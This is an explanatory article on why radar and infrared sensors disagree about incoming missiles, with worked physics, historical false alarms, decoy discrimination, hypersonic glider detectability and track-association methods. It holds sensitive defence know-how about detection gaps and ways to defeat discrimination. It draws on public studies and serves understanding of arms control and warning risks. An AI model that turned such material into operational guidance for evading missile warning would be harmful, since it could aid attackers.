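# When radar and infrared sensors disagree about an incoming missile: how missile defence and nuclear warning systems reconcile them

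## What do radar and infrared sensors see during a missile's flight?

A ballistic missile burns its rocket engines for the first few minutes of its flight and then coasts to its target, mostly through space. Militaries watch for such missiles mainly with infrared sensors, which detect heat, and radars, which send out radio waves and detect the echoes. The United States and Russia both run infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket engine, and early-warning radars, large ground radars that detect missiles once they rise above the horizon.

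Missile warning systems use radar and infrared sensors to detect a launch and tell leaders or forces whether an attack is under way. Missile defence systems use them to track and intercept an incoming missile or its warhead, the part that carries the explosive. In both systems, the two kinds of sensor sometimes disagree, and people or software have minutes or seconds to decide which report to act on. Many of these disagreements arise from what each sensor can measure at each point of the flight, so this section follows one missile from launch to impact.

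An intercontinental missile fired at a target 10,000 km away flies for about 30 minutes. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes (the boost phase). The missile then releases its payload, which coasts for more than twenty minutes along an arc that peaks about 1,300 km up (midcourse). The fall back through the atmosphere (re-entry) takes less than a minute.

### Boost

During boost, a missile's exhaust plume is hot enough for a satellite 36,000 km away to detect it against the Earth. The AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air Force teaching text, describes how the American Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in the early 1970s, did this. They were in geosynchronous orbit, circling at the rate the Earth turns and so staying over the same region. Each satellite spun six times a minute, and every turn swept an array of heat-sensitive cells (2,000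 on the early satellites, more than 6,000 on the later ones) across the face of the Earth. It therefore scanned a given spot every ten seconds, or about 18 times during a three-minute burn. When a cell passed over a hot source, it produced a signal proportional to the source's intensity, which the satellite sent to a ground station for processing. The satellites that replaced these, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), can also stare at one area while they scan a wider one. This helps them detect short-range missiles, which give off less heat, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

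Such a satellite measures direction and brightness. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how processors on the newest American satellites will turn raw images into two-dimensional tracks. A track is a sensor's running estimate of one object's position and velocity, with its uncertainty. Each two-dimensional track contains the missile's position in the image, its motion through the field of view and its brightness.

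The satellite does not measure the missile's distance. A bright dot in its image shows that the plume is somewhere along a straight line from the satellite, but not how far along. In the first seconds this hardly matters, because the missile is near the ground and the line meets the ground close to the launch pad. The error becomes large as the missile climbs. If the line of sight slopes down at 45 degrees and the missile is 100 km up, the line meets the ground 100 km from the point directly below the missile. Software can narrow down the position by assuming a typical climb for that type of missile, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption.

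A second satellite removes most of the problem by supplying another line of sight from a different place. The plume is where the two lines meet. In practice, small errors in both lines mean they don't quite meet, so software picks the point that fits both best. The Primer calls this stereo processing. By its account, three satellites could cover most of the globe, but more are needed to see the same region from two sides.

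When the engines stop, this kind of satellite loses the missile. It detects the short infrared wavelengths that hot exhaust emits. Detectors for Russia's planned geostationary satellites, for example, work between roughly 1 and 3 micrometres, according to Hendrickx in *EKS*. An object near room temperature radiates most strongly at about 10 micrometres, outside that range, and so does the Earth behind it.

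Gravity alone shapes most of the path after burnout, so a good estimate of the missile's position and velocity at burnout is enough to forecast where the warhead will land. On a 10,000 km flight, the burnout speed is about 7 km per second. An error of one metre per second in estimating that speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 km, and an error of 10 metres per second moves it by 60 km.

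### The radar and its horizon

A radar measures an object's distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. The echo from an object 3,000 km away arrives a fiftieth of a second after the pulse is sent. The direction of the beam gives the angle, so a single radar can fix the object's position in three dimensions. The change in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

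The Primer describes PAVE PAWS, a type of American early-warning radar, as having two flat faces with about 1,800 active antenna elements each. Computers steer the beam electronically and can shift it in milliseconds, while a turning dish might need up to a minute. The radar can detect an object the size of a small car at about 5,600 km. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so at 3,700 km the same radar could detect something that reflects only a fifth as much.

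However powerful the radar, the Earth gets in the way. Take a radar at sea level and a line that leaves it exactly horizontally. An object at height $h$ comes into view when it reaches that line. The centre of the Earth, the radar and the object then form a right-angled triangle, and the distance along the ground from the radar to the point beneath the object is

$$d = R \arccos\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

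where $R$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. For an object 1,000 km up, the ratio is 6,371/7,371, or 0.864. The angle with that cosine is 30.2 degrees, and 30.2 degrees of the Earth's surface is about 3,360 km. An object 200 km up, which is a plausible height for a missile at the end of its burn, comes into view only within about 1,580 km.

(This ignores refraction. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which extends the view a little. But early-warning radars usually keep their lowest beam a few degrees above the horizontal, and that costs more distance than refraction gains.)

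A missile on the lowest-speed path to a target 10,000 km away climbs through an altitude of 1,000 km about 8 minutes after launch, having covered some 2,760 km of ground. A radar that first detects it at that moment, from 3,360 km farther along the ground, is about 6,100 km from the launch site. An infrared satellite can detect the plume within about the first minute, once the missile is above any thick cloud, so its report comes some seven minutes before the radar's. A radar at the target could not detect the missile until about 21 minutes after launch, 11 minutes before impact. These times assume that the missile leaves the ground at full speed, and a real burn adds a minute or two to them.

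This is why the United States put early-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, closer to the missiles' likely paths. A radar placed even closer can detect a missile during its boost phase. According to CSIS, the TPY-2, a transportable American radar, does this from forward sites such as those in Japan, though a long-range missile eventually flies out of its view.

The meaning of an empty radar screen therefore depends on how much time has passed since the reported launch. At five minutes, the radar in the example would show nothing even if the missile were real. An empty screen at fifteen minutes would be strong evidence that something is wrong with either the report or the radar.

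### Midcourse and re-entry

After burnout, the warhead usually separates from the rest of the missile. CSIS's *How It Works* describes a "flying junk pile" of launch debris around it, along with any decoys the attacker has added. The warhead and these objects are together called the threat complex. They coast together because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in the vacuum of space. Missile defence at this stage depends on discrimination, which means telling the warhead from the decoys, debris and spent rocket parts.

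Early-warning radars use ultra-high frequencies, with waves around 70 cm long. These suit searching and tracking over great distances, but CSIS says such radars have little ability to discriminate. X-band radars, with waves of about 3 cm, produce much sharper images, partly because a higher frequency allows each pulse to span a wider band of frequencies. The smallest separation in range that a radar can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice that bandwidth. A bandwidth of 10 megahertz gives a limit of 15 metres, which is longer than any warhead, while 1 gigahertz gives a limit of 15 cm, which is fine enough to make out a warhead's parts.

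The drawback is a narrow field of view. The American Sea-Based X-band Radar, which is mounted on a converted oil platform, covers an arc of only 25 degrees and relies on other sensors for the target's location and path.

Infrared sensors are used again in midcourse, but these have a different design and look in a different direction. They view objects from the side, against the cold of space, where even a cool object stands out. A satellite in low orbit can observe the threat complex this way, and so can an interceptor's seeker, the usually infrared sensor it carries to find its target. Both measure how warm an object is and how that changes over time, which a radar cannot do. To a distant infrared sensor, however, the object may be a single point of light, so the sensor cannot measure size, shape and motion in the ways a radar can.

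During re-entry, air resistance helps distinguish light decoys from the warhead. The decoys slow down sharply, while the warhead keeps most of its speed and heats up until it glows. Radar and infrared sensors near the target can both observe this, but a warhead moving at 7 km per second covers the last 100 km of altitude in well under a minute.

### Two jobs and two kinds of error

Missile warning and missile defence share much of their hardware. According to CSIS, an ordinary American early-warning radar differs from one upgraded for missile defence mostly in its software. But the two systems are used to answer different questions, and a wrong answer has different consequences for each.

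A false alarm is a report of a missile or attack that does not exist. A missed detection is a real missile that a sensor or system fails to report. Any sensor has to trade one against the other, because it needs a threshold for how strong a signal must be before it counts. Suppose each of the 6,000 cells on one of the later Defense Support Program satellites took only one reading per turn, and random noise pushed one reading in a million over the threshold. The satellite would then register a false source about every 28 minutes. Raising the threshold would make false alarms rarer, but the satellite would miss dimmer missiles. Engineers can instead require several detections in a row that line up as a plausible flight path. That works well against random noise, but each extra look adds ten seconds.

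In missile warning, a false alarm could at worst lead a government to launch nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked it. A missed detection takes away some or all of the half hour of warning its leaders would have had. In missile defence, engaging an object that is not a warhead wastes an interceptor, and missing a real warhead lets it through. A defender who cannot reliably tell warheads from other objects will sensibly shoot at several, but a government cannot hedge in that way when deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way.

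### The sensors now in service

The United States is replacing its infrared missile-warning satellites. In *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, Albon reported on 1 October 2026 that the US Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, more than fifty years after the first launch. That leaves SBIRS as the main system, with six geosynchronous satellites and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits, which linger over the far north, where geosynchronous satellites have poor coverage. In *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*, an official account from August 2026, Sodders wrote that the first next-generation satellite had been ready for launch since January.

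The Space Force wants to drop the polar part of that next generation and rely on satellites in lower orbits, but a House committee voted to authorise $415 million to keep it going, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*. Smith (2026) reported in July, in *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*, that the first operational batch of the low-orbit network will include 28 tracking satellites and should begin service in 2027. GAO doubts that the wider programme can keep to its schedule.

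A CSIS list of American radars from about 2017 includes upgraded early-warning radars at Beale in California, Fylingdales in England and Thule (now Pituffik) in Greenland. The radars at Cape Cod and at Clear in Alaska were still being upgraded at the time. The larger Cobra Dane radar stands at the far end of the Aleutian Islands.

Russia's early-warning radars are in better shape than its satellites. *Early warning*, a public status list kept by the analyst Pavel Podvig, shows working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus for 2026. One of the ten is Armavir in the south, which Ukrainian drones hit in May 2024, and it is not publicly clear whether its two radars are running again. Russia has launched six satellites of the current type since 2015. The list shows four that may have been working in January 2026, but Podvig had counted only one in *Russian Nuclear Forces* in late December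 2025.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Sensors can disagree about whether an object exists. For example, a satellite may report a launch when a radar that should by then have the missile in view finds nothing. The heat may have come from something else (the old American satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions), or the radar may have failed.

Radar and infrared sensors can disagree about where an object is. For example, an infrared sensor's line of sight might pass 30 km from the position a radar gives. Either both sensors measured the same object and at least one measurement is inaccurate, or they detected different objects.

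Radar and infrared data can also conflict about what an object is. For example, the radar's measurements may fit a warhead while an interceptor's infrared seeker shows the same object cooling as fast as an empty balloon would.

The main question in missile warning is whether a missile is there, while in missile defence it is what each detected object is. Both also require knowing where the objects are, because a radar image and a temperature reading contradict each other only if they belong to the same object.

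## Why do the two sensors disagree about the same object?

A radar and an infrared satellite can both work correctly and still disagree about the same missile. Sometimes one of them cannot see the missile yet, or has detected something harmless. At other times both have measured the same object correctly, but the properties they measured point to different conclusions.

### One sensor cannot detect the object yet

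A radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, so the lack of a radar detection is not evidence against a satellite's report until the missile should have risen above that horizon. For an intercontinental missile fired at the United States, Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, put the gap between satellite and radar detection at about nine minutes, from one minute after launch to ten.

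This gap is longer for some weapons, such as a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into a low orbit and then fires a small engine to bring it down before it completes an orbit. Radars can detect an ordinary warhead from 4,000 or 5,000 km away because it climbs so high, but a warhead orbiting at 120 km stays below a radar's horizon until it is perhaps 1,000 km away. In Wright and Fetter's example, the flight lasts 20 minutes and the radars detect the weapon only after 15. The sensors would therefore disagree for 14 of the 20 minutes, compared with 9 minutes of the ordinary missile's 30-minute flight.

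If radar shows nothing at twelve minutes, operators have reason to seriously doubt a report of an ordinary missile, but no reason to doubt a report of this kind of weapon. So they need to know what kind of rocket took off before they can interpret the empty screen. They may be able to identify it from satellite data if they have observed the same rocket in earlier tests.

Infrared satellites miss roughly the first minute of a missile's flight because the lower atmosphere absorbs the wavelengths they use, and they lose the missile again when its engines stop. A radar may therefore detect a coasting object whose plume no satellite recorded. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 only after three of its four stages had burned out below the radars' horizon. The part of the flight they observed resembled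 that of an American submarine-launched missile.

### Sunlight, fires and afterburners

Sunlight reflected from clouds is the main natural source of false signals for an infrared satellite. Designers reduce it by choosing wavelengths that the air absorbs. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb strongly near 2.7 micrometres, and carbon dioxide also absorbs near 4.3. Sunlight that bounces off a low cloud passes through the absorbing air on the way down and again on the way up, so little of it reaches the satellite. A rocket's exhaust consists largely of the same two gases, but because they are hot, they radiate strongly at these wavelengths. The plume stands out once the rocket has climbed above most of the absorbing air.

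This choice delays detection. Forden and colleagues estimate that a satellite working at 2.7 micrometres first detects a missile at a height of 10 to 15 km. When the satellite views the launch site at a shallow angle, through a long stretch of air, the 4.3 micrometre signal does not appear until the missile reaches 30 to 40 km.

The filter also works poorly on high clouds. The top of a thunderstorm can rise above most of the water vapour, so sunlight reflected from it crosses much less absorbing air. Low clouds can also look bright to the satellite if the Sun, the cloud and the satellite nearly line up, because the cloud then reflects light in one direction, like a mirror, instead of scattering it in all directions. Geoffrey Forden, in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), gave the example of an image that an American satellite took during a rocket launch from California in November 2006. Clouds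 near the Earth's edge appeared far brighter than clouds in another image taken at local noon, although both images exaggerate the background because they add together several minutes of exposures. Forden suggested that a storm front could look like a moving missile if the Sun lit up one thundercloud after another.

Infrared satellites usually distinguish a missile from other heat sources by its motion. The American Defense Support Program satellites divided the ground into squares about 1 km across and measured each one every ten seconds. Software compared each bright reading with those from ten seconds before and after. In that time, a missile had usually moved to another square, while a forest fire had not.

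A military jet using its afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, is harder to rule out. Its exhaust contains the same hot gases as a rocket's, and it often flies above much of the water vapour. At twice the speed of sound, it covers about 6 km in ten seconds, so it passes the motion test. But it does not keep climbing and accelerating like a missile, and a few more scans will normally show this.

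Auroras are another possible source of false alarms. They glow at heights of 100 km or more, where there is almost no air above them to absorb their light. However, an aurora spreads across a large area and flickers, while a distant missile plume is a single point that moves along a smooth path. Auroras can also reflect radio waves, so they may disturb a radar at the same time.

### The Earth's edge and the Earth's face

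The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with reflected sunlight differently. The American satellites viewed the whole face of the Earth from geosynchronous orbit and used filters and software to remove the background. The first Soviet satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed American missile fields near the Earth's edge, so that a rising missile would soon appear against black space.

They did this from long, narrow orbits that carried them high above northern Europe. Podvig calculates that a satellite could see a missile's plume against space only if the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizontal as seen from the missile. This limit follows from the same triangle that determines a radar's horizon. A line that slopes down at 12 degrees from a point 140 km up just touches the ground. For the line to clear the lowest 60 km of atmosphere as well, the point must be about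 200 km up, roughly where a missile's burn ends. Each satellite met this condition for only about six hours a day. Four satellites were enough for continuous coverage, but the full system had nine.

Western analysts have usually attributed the Soviet choice to a lack of sensors that could pick out a plume against the Earth. Podvig agrees that this was one reason but gives several others. The Soviet military wanted warning of missiles launched from American soil, and did not consider submarine-launched missiles enough of a threat to justify the effort. A geosynchronous satellite directly above the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory. The early satellites also lasted only about two years, and putting them into geosynchronous orbit would have cost more.

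Each view produces its own false signals. A satellite that looks down at the whole Earth picks up fires, high clouds and anything else hot or shiny on the surface. A satellite that looks at the Earth's edge avoids most of these, but at sunrise and sunset over a missile field, the Sun can lie almost directly behind the field from the satellite's position. Sunlight can then blind the sensor or reflect off clouds towards it. This was the likely physical cause of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Podvig also mentions a later explanation, that the software could not cope with such reflections, and both explanations can be true.

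The remedy is a second satellite in a different place, since clouds rarely reflect sunlight towards both at once. The Soviet Union spaced the nine orbits partly for this reason. From 1984 it also kept a geosynchronous satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from another direction. According to Hendrickx, a second generation of satellites that could detect missiles against the background of the Earth followed in 1991.

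### The Moon, meteors and satellites

Clouds and fires do not cause false alarms on an early-warning radar, but other things do. In 1960, echoes from the Moon caused one at a new American radar in Greenland.

When a radar times an echo, it normally counts from its most recent pulse. If it sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, an echo from 6,000 km away arrives just as the next pulse leaves, and the radar matches any later echo to the wrong pulse. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so its echo takes 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, so it places the Moon somewhere within 6,000 km. Changing the interval between pulses reveals the error, because the Moon's false distance jumps while the distance of a nearby object stays the same.

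Meteors leave trails of electrically charged air around 100 km up that briefly reflect radio waves. They enter the atmosphere at 11 to 72 km per second, faster than any ballistic warhead, so a radar can rule them out as warheads by measuring their speed if the echo lasts long enough. A large meteor may also produce a flash that an infrared satellite detects, in which case both sensors would register the same harmless object.

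Satellites are a more persistent problem because they move at nearly the speed of a long-range warhead. An object 300 km up stays in a circular orbit if it moves at 7.73 km per second. If it slows by 60 metres per second, it will dip into the atmosphere half an orbit later. A radar therefore needs a long and accurate track to tell whether an unfamiliar object will come down. It can also check the object against a catalogue of known satellites, but that does not help with a new launch.

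### Echoes and heat

Even when both sensors have the real objects in view, they may disagree about which one is the warhead. The strength of a radar echo depends on an object's shape, its material and the angle from which the radar views it. A flat metal plate 1 metre square returns a very strong echo to an X-band radar when it faces the radar squarely, but turning it by one degree reduces the echo to about a fiftieth of that strength. A metal sphere returns the same echo from every angle.

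Infrared brightness depends on other things. For an object that gives off its own heat, the signal that reaches a sensor is

$$E = \frac{\varepsilon A\,B(T)}{r^2}$$

where $A$ is the area facing the sensor, $r$ is the distance and $B(T)$ is the radiation that a perfect emitter at temperature $T$ gives off in the sensor's band of wavelengths. The emissivity, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of that radiation which the real surface emits. A single reading cannot separate temperature from area. A large, cool object can be exactly as bright as a small, hot one.

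Kitzman (2001) studied this problem for pieces of hot solid fuel, which some missiles scatter around their warheads, in *Parametric Multispectral Infrared Bulk Filtering for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*. Kitzman's illustrative warhead has a temperature of 350 kelvin (77°C) and an emissive area (emissivity times surface area) of about 1 square metre. The fuel fragments average 1,200 kelvin and have emissive areas of 0.002 to 0.018 square metres. At a wavelength of 7.35 micrometres, the fuel emits about 65 times as much infrared per square metre of emissive area as the warhead. A fragment with an emissive area of 0.015 square metres, roughly 12 cm across, therefore looks about as bright as the warhead at that wavelength.

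A sensor can tell the fragment from the warhead by measuring a second band of wavelengths. At 9.65 micrometres the hotter surface emits only 28 times as much per unit area as the cooler one, so the same fragment is less than half as bright as the warhead. Frank (2001) reports in *Introduction to Programs* that Kitzman's method identified hot fuel correctly more than 96% of the time. The measurements were simulated, and the properties of each type of object were known in advance.

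Radar could probably tell that pair apart easily, because one object is much smaller than the other. The problem is reversed for a warhead and a metal-coated balloon. Radio waves reflect from the balloon's outer surface, so even a thin balloon can return much the same echo as a solid object of the same shape.

The difference may show when the objects pass from sunlight into the Earth's shadow. Suppose both start at 300 kelvin (27°C) and radiate perfectly, and ignore the heat they receive from the Earth. An object with 1 kg of material behind each square metre of surface cools by more than 20 degrees in the first minute, while one with 100 kg behind each square metre cools by about a quarter of a degree. An infrared sensor that can measure temperature and watch for long enough could tell them apart, even though the radar data did not distinguish them.

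An attacker can try to remove such differences. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) argues that decoys can effectively imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible appearance. The attacker can also disguise the warhead so that it no longer matches what the defence expects. The radar and the infrared sensor might then agree on a wrong identification.

The Army Science Board (1989), a panel that advised the US Army, was less pessimistic about the defence's chances. It thought an attacker could probably defeat any one measurement, but would find it much harder to defeat them all. A light decoy, for example, might wobble after release in a way that radar could detect. The panel admitted that it could not fully quantify the advantage of combining measurements, and it had never seen the Soviet decoys it was assessing. The American Physical Society likewise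 had no public details of the devices that countries such as North Korea have developed, so neither judgement rests on tests against an adversary's real decoys.

The panel also found that, in American tests, radar measurements of mock warheads and decoys were fairly consistent, but infrared measurements almost always differed from the best available model in brightness, spectrum or how they changed over time. Many of the instruments had not been calibrated in flight, which made the discrepancies hard to explain. So if an infrared reading does not fit a warhead, the prediction of what a warhead should look like may be wrong. The evidence is old, and more recent measurements are mostly secret.

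### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

A nuclear explosion at high altitude would disturb both sensors, but in different ways. It creates a huge region of electrically charged gas that weakens and bends radar signals. In a 1963 military study of a much smaller and thinner region of this kind, cited by the American Physical Society, tracking errors at ultra-high frequencies averaged 4 km, and the apparent size of objects varied by a factor of 10,000. The weakening decreases with the square of the frequency, so an X-band radar's signals would be weakened about 500 times less than those of an early-warning radar with 70 cm waves.

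The effect on infrared sensors is less certain. The American Physical Society warns that the glow might prevent an interceptor's seeker from finding its target. The Army Science Board thought that the glow would be brief and that satellites could look from other directions, though it acknowledged major uncertainties about longer-lasting effects. Both could be right, because a seeker can't view the target from another direction as satellites can.

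### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider launches on a large rocket, separates from it and then glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can steer. A satellite can detect the rocket as easily as any other of its size, but the glider is harder to detect after it separates.

Tracy and Wright modelled a long-range glider that begins its glide ten minutes after launch, at a height of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second. An object 50 km up comes over a sea-level radar's horizon at about 800 km. If the radar's lowest beam points 3 degrees above the horizontal, the distance shrinks to about 530 km, which the glider would cover in a minute and a half at 6 km per second. (By the end of a long flight it would have slowed down, and the radar would have somewhat longer.)

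Air friction heats the glider, so a satellite might be able to follow it, though its brightness is disputed. Brightness is usually measured in kilowatts per steradian (kW/sr), the power emitted into a cone of a standard width. For a glider moving at 6 km per second, Tracy and Wright's model gives about 43 kW/sr in the narrow band that the Defense Support Program used, compared with an estimated detection threshold of 20 kW/sr. In the wider band assumed for the newer SBIRS satellites, it gives about 370, compared with a threshold of 6.

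Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, simulated the airflow in more detail and got far lower figures, about 3 in the narrow band and 22 in the wide one. They trace much of the difference to the angle at which the glider flies. Tracy and Wright assumed that it produced 2.6 times as much lift as drag, but their temperatures implied that its nose was raised by only 5.5 degrees. Candler and Leyva found that at that angle the ratio would be 0.4 and the glider could not hold its height. At the correct angle of 14 degrees, the upper surface, which faces the satellite, is sheltered from the flow and stays cooler. The objection is strong because the assumed ratio and the implied angle cannot both be right.

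SBIRS could detect this glider on either estimate, but on the lower one the glider's signal is about 4 times the detection threshold instead of 60. That threshold comes from a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite of that type, since the real figure is secret. The older satellites, which the United States has now retired, would have missed the glider on Candler and Leyva's figures. A boosting rocket is much brighter. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) assumes 10,000 kilowatts per steradian for an intercontinental missile's plume, about 450 times Candler and Leyva's wide-band figure for the glider. Slower gliders heat up less than this one and are dimmer still. Wright and Tracy note in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) that American designers have concentrated on these slower gliders.

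A satellite could therefore report a launch, followed by a faint track or none, while a radar searches the path of an ordinary warhead and finds nothing. As with the orbital weapon, an empty radar screen at fifteen minutes would not show that the launch report was false.

### The sensor is right and the display is wrong

A sensor's data passes through filters, computers and communication links before a person reads it, and any of them can introduce an error. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training simulation into a live computer. The raw satellite data showed no launches. In 1980, a faulty computer chip also produced false warnings.

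Smaller errors can also make the sensors disagree. If one sensor's clock is off by one second, a warhead moving at 7 km per second will appear about 7 km from its true position. A broken communications link may look the same as a sensor with nothing to report, unless the system sends regular test messages to show that the link is working.

Raw data is the best check on such faults, but designers differ in how much of it they keep. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Defense Support Program satellites sent only about half of one percent of their infrared data to the ground. Onboard filters removed the rest. Russian satellites sent nearly all of theirs, at about 15 times the American data rate, but covered a much smaller area. According to Podvig, the first Soviet satellites also carried several smaller telescopes, whose wide-angle images gave operators a second way to check an alarm. The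 American approach made worldwide coverage practical, but nobody could later examine the data the filters had removed.

These causes leave different patterns in the two reports, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Infrared report | Radar report | Observation that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile still below the radar's horizon | Plume | Nothing | A radar closer to the launch, or the same radar once the missile should be in view |
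| Engines already off | Nothing now | Moving object | Earlier satellite data from the area where the object's path began |
| Sunlight on clouds | One or more bright sources | Nothing, even once a missile should be in view | A satellite at a different angle |
| Forest fire | Hot source that stays in place | Nothing | Repeated scans |
| Aircraft afterburner | Moving hot source | Nothing at long range | Later scans, to see whether it keeps climbing and accelerating |
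| The Moon | No plume | Echo at a false distance | A change in the interval between pulses |
| Meteor | Nothing, or a brief flash | Brief echo | Speed, and another look seconds later |
| Orbiting satellite | No plume | Object at nearly missile speed | A longer track and a catalogue of known satellites |
| Balloon decoy | Rapid cooling | Echo like a warhead's | Temperature and wobble over time |
| Hot fuel fragment | As bright as a warhead in one band | Much smaller object | A second infrared band |
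| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Bright background | Weak or displaced echoes | A higher-frequency radar, or a satellite viewing from another direction |
| Hypersonic glider | Plume, then a faint moving source or nothing | Nothing until it is a few hundred kilometres away | A radar near its path, or infrared satellites in low orbit |
| Processing or communications fault | Display does not match the raw data | Display does not match the raw data | Raw data from each sensor, sent over a separate link |

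## How does a system decide that two detections are the same object?

When a radar's data fit a warhead and a seeker's data fit an empty balloon, the object may be a decoy. But the radar may instead have measured a warhead and the seeker a balloon 500 metres away, with software wrongly matching the two. In that case, both sensors are right and the contradiction comes entirely from the incorrect match.

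Association means deciding which tracks from different sensors belong to the same object. Software first converts the tracks to a common time and frame of reference, and corrects for known errors in each sensor's position and pointing. It then rules out pairs that are too far apart and chooses the best set of pairs from the rest.

Pairing the wrong detections can send a missile defence interceptor towards a balloon. In missile warning, a pairing error is more likely to produce a wrong count. If software fails to pair a satellite's track of a rising missile with a radar's later track of its warhead, one missile appears as two.

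### A common frame and a common time

A seeker measures only direction, from an interceptor moving at several kilometres per second. To compare its detections with a radar's three-dimensional positions, software calculates where each object on the radar's list should appear in the seeker's image. This requires the interceptor's position and the direction in which the seeker points. If that direction is wrong by 0.1 degrees, objects 500 km away appear about 870 metres from where they should be.

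The sensors also take their measurements at different times, so software uses the laws of motion to move each track to a common time. An error of 10 metres per second in the estimated speed puts the predicted position off by 600 metres after a minute. In missile warning, a radar may first detect a warhead four minutes after a satellite has lost the plume, and by then the same speed error puts the position off by roughly 2.4 km.

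Operators can remove some pointing error in advance by checking an infrared sensor against stars and a radar against satellites in well-known orbits. Any remaining error that shifts all of a sensor's measurements in the same way is called bias, and taking more measurements does not average it out. Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, note that errors in an interceptor's position and pointing can appear as a common offset between the radar's tracks and the seeker's. Treating these errors as a common offset is an approximation. If the interceptor has rolled by an unknown amount, for example, the whole image turns, and objects near its edge move the most.

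### Ruling out pairs

The distance in kilometres between two tracks is a poor guide to whether they match, because a sensor's errors are larger in some directions than in others. A radar might measure an object's range to within 100 metres but its position across the beam only to within 1 km. If another sensor's estimate differs from the radar's by 1.5 km across the beam, the two could easily belong to the same object, but if they differ by just 0.5 km in range, they almost certainly do not.

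Software therefore uses a statistical distance, which measures the gap relative to the expected error:

$$d^2 = (x-y)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (x-y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two sensors' position estimates, written as columns of coordinates, and $\mathsf T$ turns a column into a row. $S$ is the covariance matrix of the difference between the estimates. It contains the expected squared error in each direction and how errors in different directions vary together. If the two sensors' errors are independent, $S$ is the sum of their covariance matrices, $P$ and $Q$.

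If the combined errors are 1 km across the beam and 100 metres in range, the pair 1.5 km apart has a $d^2$ of $1.5^2/1^2$, or 2.25. The pair 0.5 km apart has a $d^2$ of $0.5^2/0.1^2$, or 25.

Gating means discarding every pair whose $d^2$ is above a chosen limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), $d^2$ for two estimates of the same object in two dimensions will exceed 9.21 only 1% of the time. In three dimensions, the equivalent limit is 11.34. In the example, a gate at 9.21 would keep the pair that is 1.5 km apart and reject the other.

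Bias can make this test fail by pushing a detection out of the right object's gate or into the wrong one's (Lewis, 2024, *Improvements to the Tracking Process*). Engineers can widen the gates to allow for bias, but wider gates also admit more wrong pairs.

### Choosing the best set of pairs

After gating, an object may still have several possible matches. The simplest method is to accept the closest pair, then the closest remaining pair, and so on. This can produce a poor overall match. Suppose a radar has tracks at 0 and 1 km, and an infrared sensor has detections at 0.9 and 2.5 km. The closest pair is 1 and 0.9, which leaves 0 to go with 2.5, and the squared distances add up to 6.26. Pairing 0 with 0.9 and 1 with 2.5 gives a total of 3.06.

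Global nearest-neighbour methods score how well the tracks in each pair match, then choose the set of pairs with the best total. If two sensors have ten tracks each and any track may stay unpaired, there are about 235 million possible sets. Assignment algorithms can find the best set without checking every one.

In *On BMD Target Tracking*, Serakos (2014) suggests an auction algorithm for matching a ship's radar tracks to a seeker's detections in ballistic missile defence. Each track starts with a penalty of zero. The software matches an unmatched detection to the track that fits it best after subtracting the penalties, then raises that track's penalty by slightly more than the gap between the best option and the next best. If the track already had a detection, that detection becomes unmatched, and the software matches it again using the new penalties. A detection that fits no existing track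 can start a new one. Once every detection is assigned, the total fit is within a small, known margin of the best possible.

The software also needs a penalty for leaving a track unpaired. If the penalty is too low, the software will miss real matches, and if it is too high, it will pair unrelated objects. *Track-to-Track Association and Ambiguity Management in the Presence of Sensor Bias* (Papageorgiou and Holender, 2011) calculates the penalty from the density of objects, the chance that each sensor tracks a given object and the rate of false tracks, all of which would be estimates in a real attack.

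### When the seeker is off by a kilometre

Consider three objects in a line, which a radar places at 0, 1 and 3 km. A seeker has an unknown bias of 1 km and fails to detect the middle object. It therefore reports the outer two at 1 and 4 km. There are six ways to pair its two detections with the radar's three objects:

| Radar object paired with the detection at 1 km | Radar object paired with the detection at 4 km | Sum of squared distances | Best common offset (km) | Sum of squares after removing the offset |
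|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 3 km (the true pairing) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 km | 3 km | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 km | 1 km | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 km | 1 km | 13 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 km | 0 km | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 km | 0 km | 20 | 1 | 18 |

Minimising squared distance picks the wrong pairing, whose total squared distance is 1, over the true one, whose total is 2. This assigns the seeker's measurement of the object at 0 km to the object at 1 km. If the object at 0 km is a warhead and the one at 1 km is a balloon, the software combines the balloon's radar echo with the warhead's temperature and treats them as belonging to a single object.

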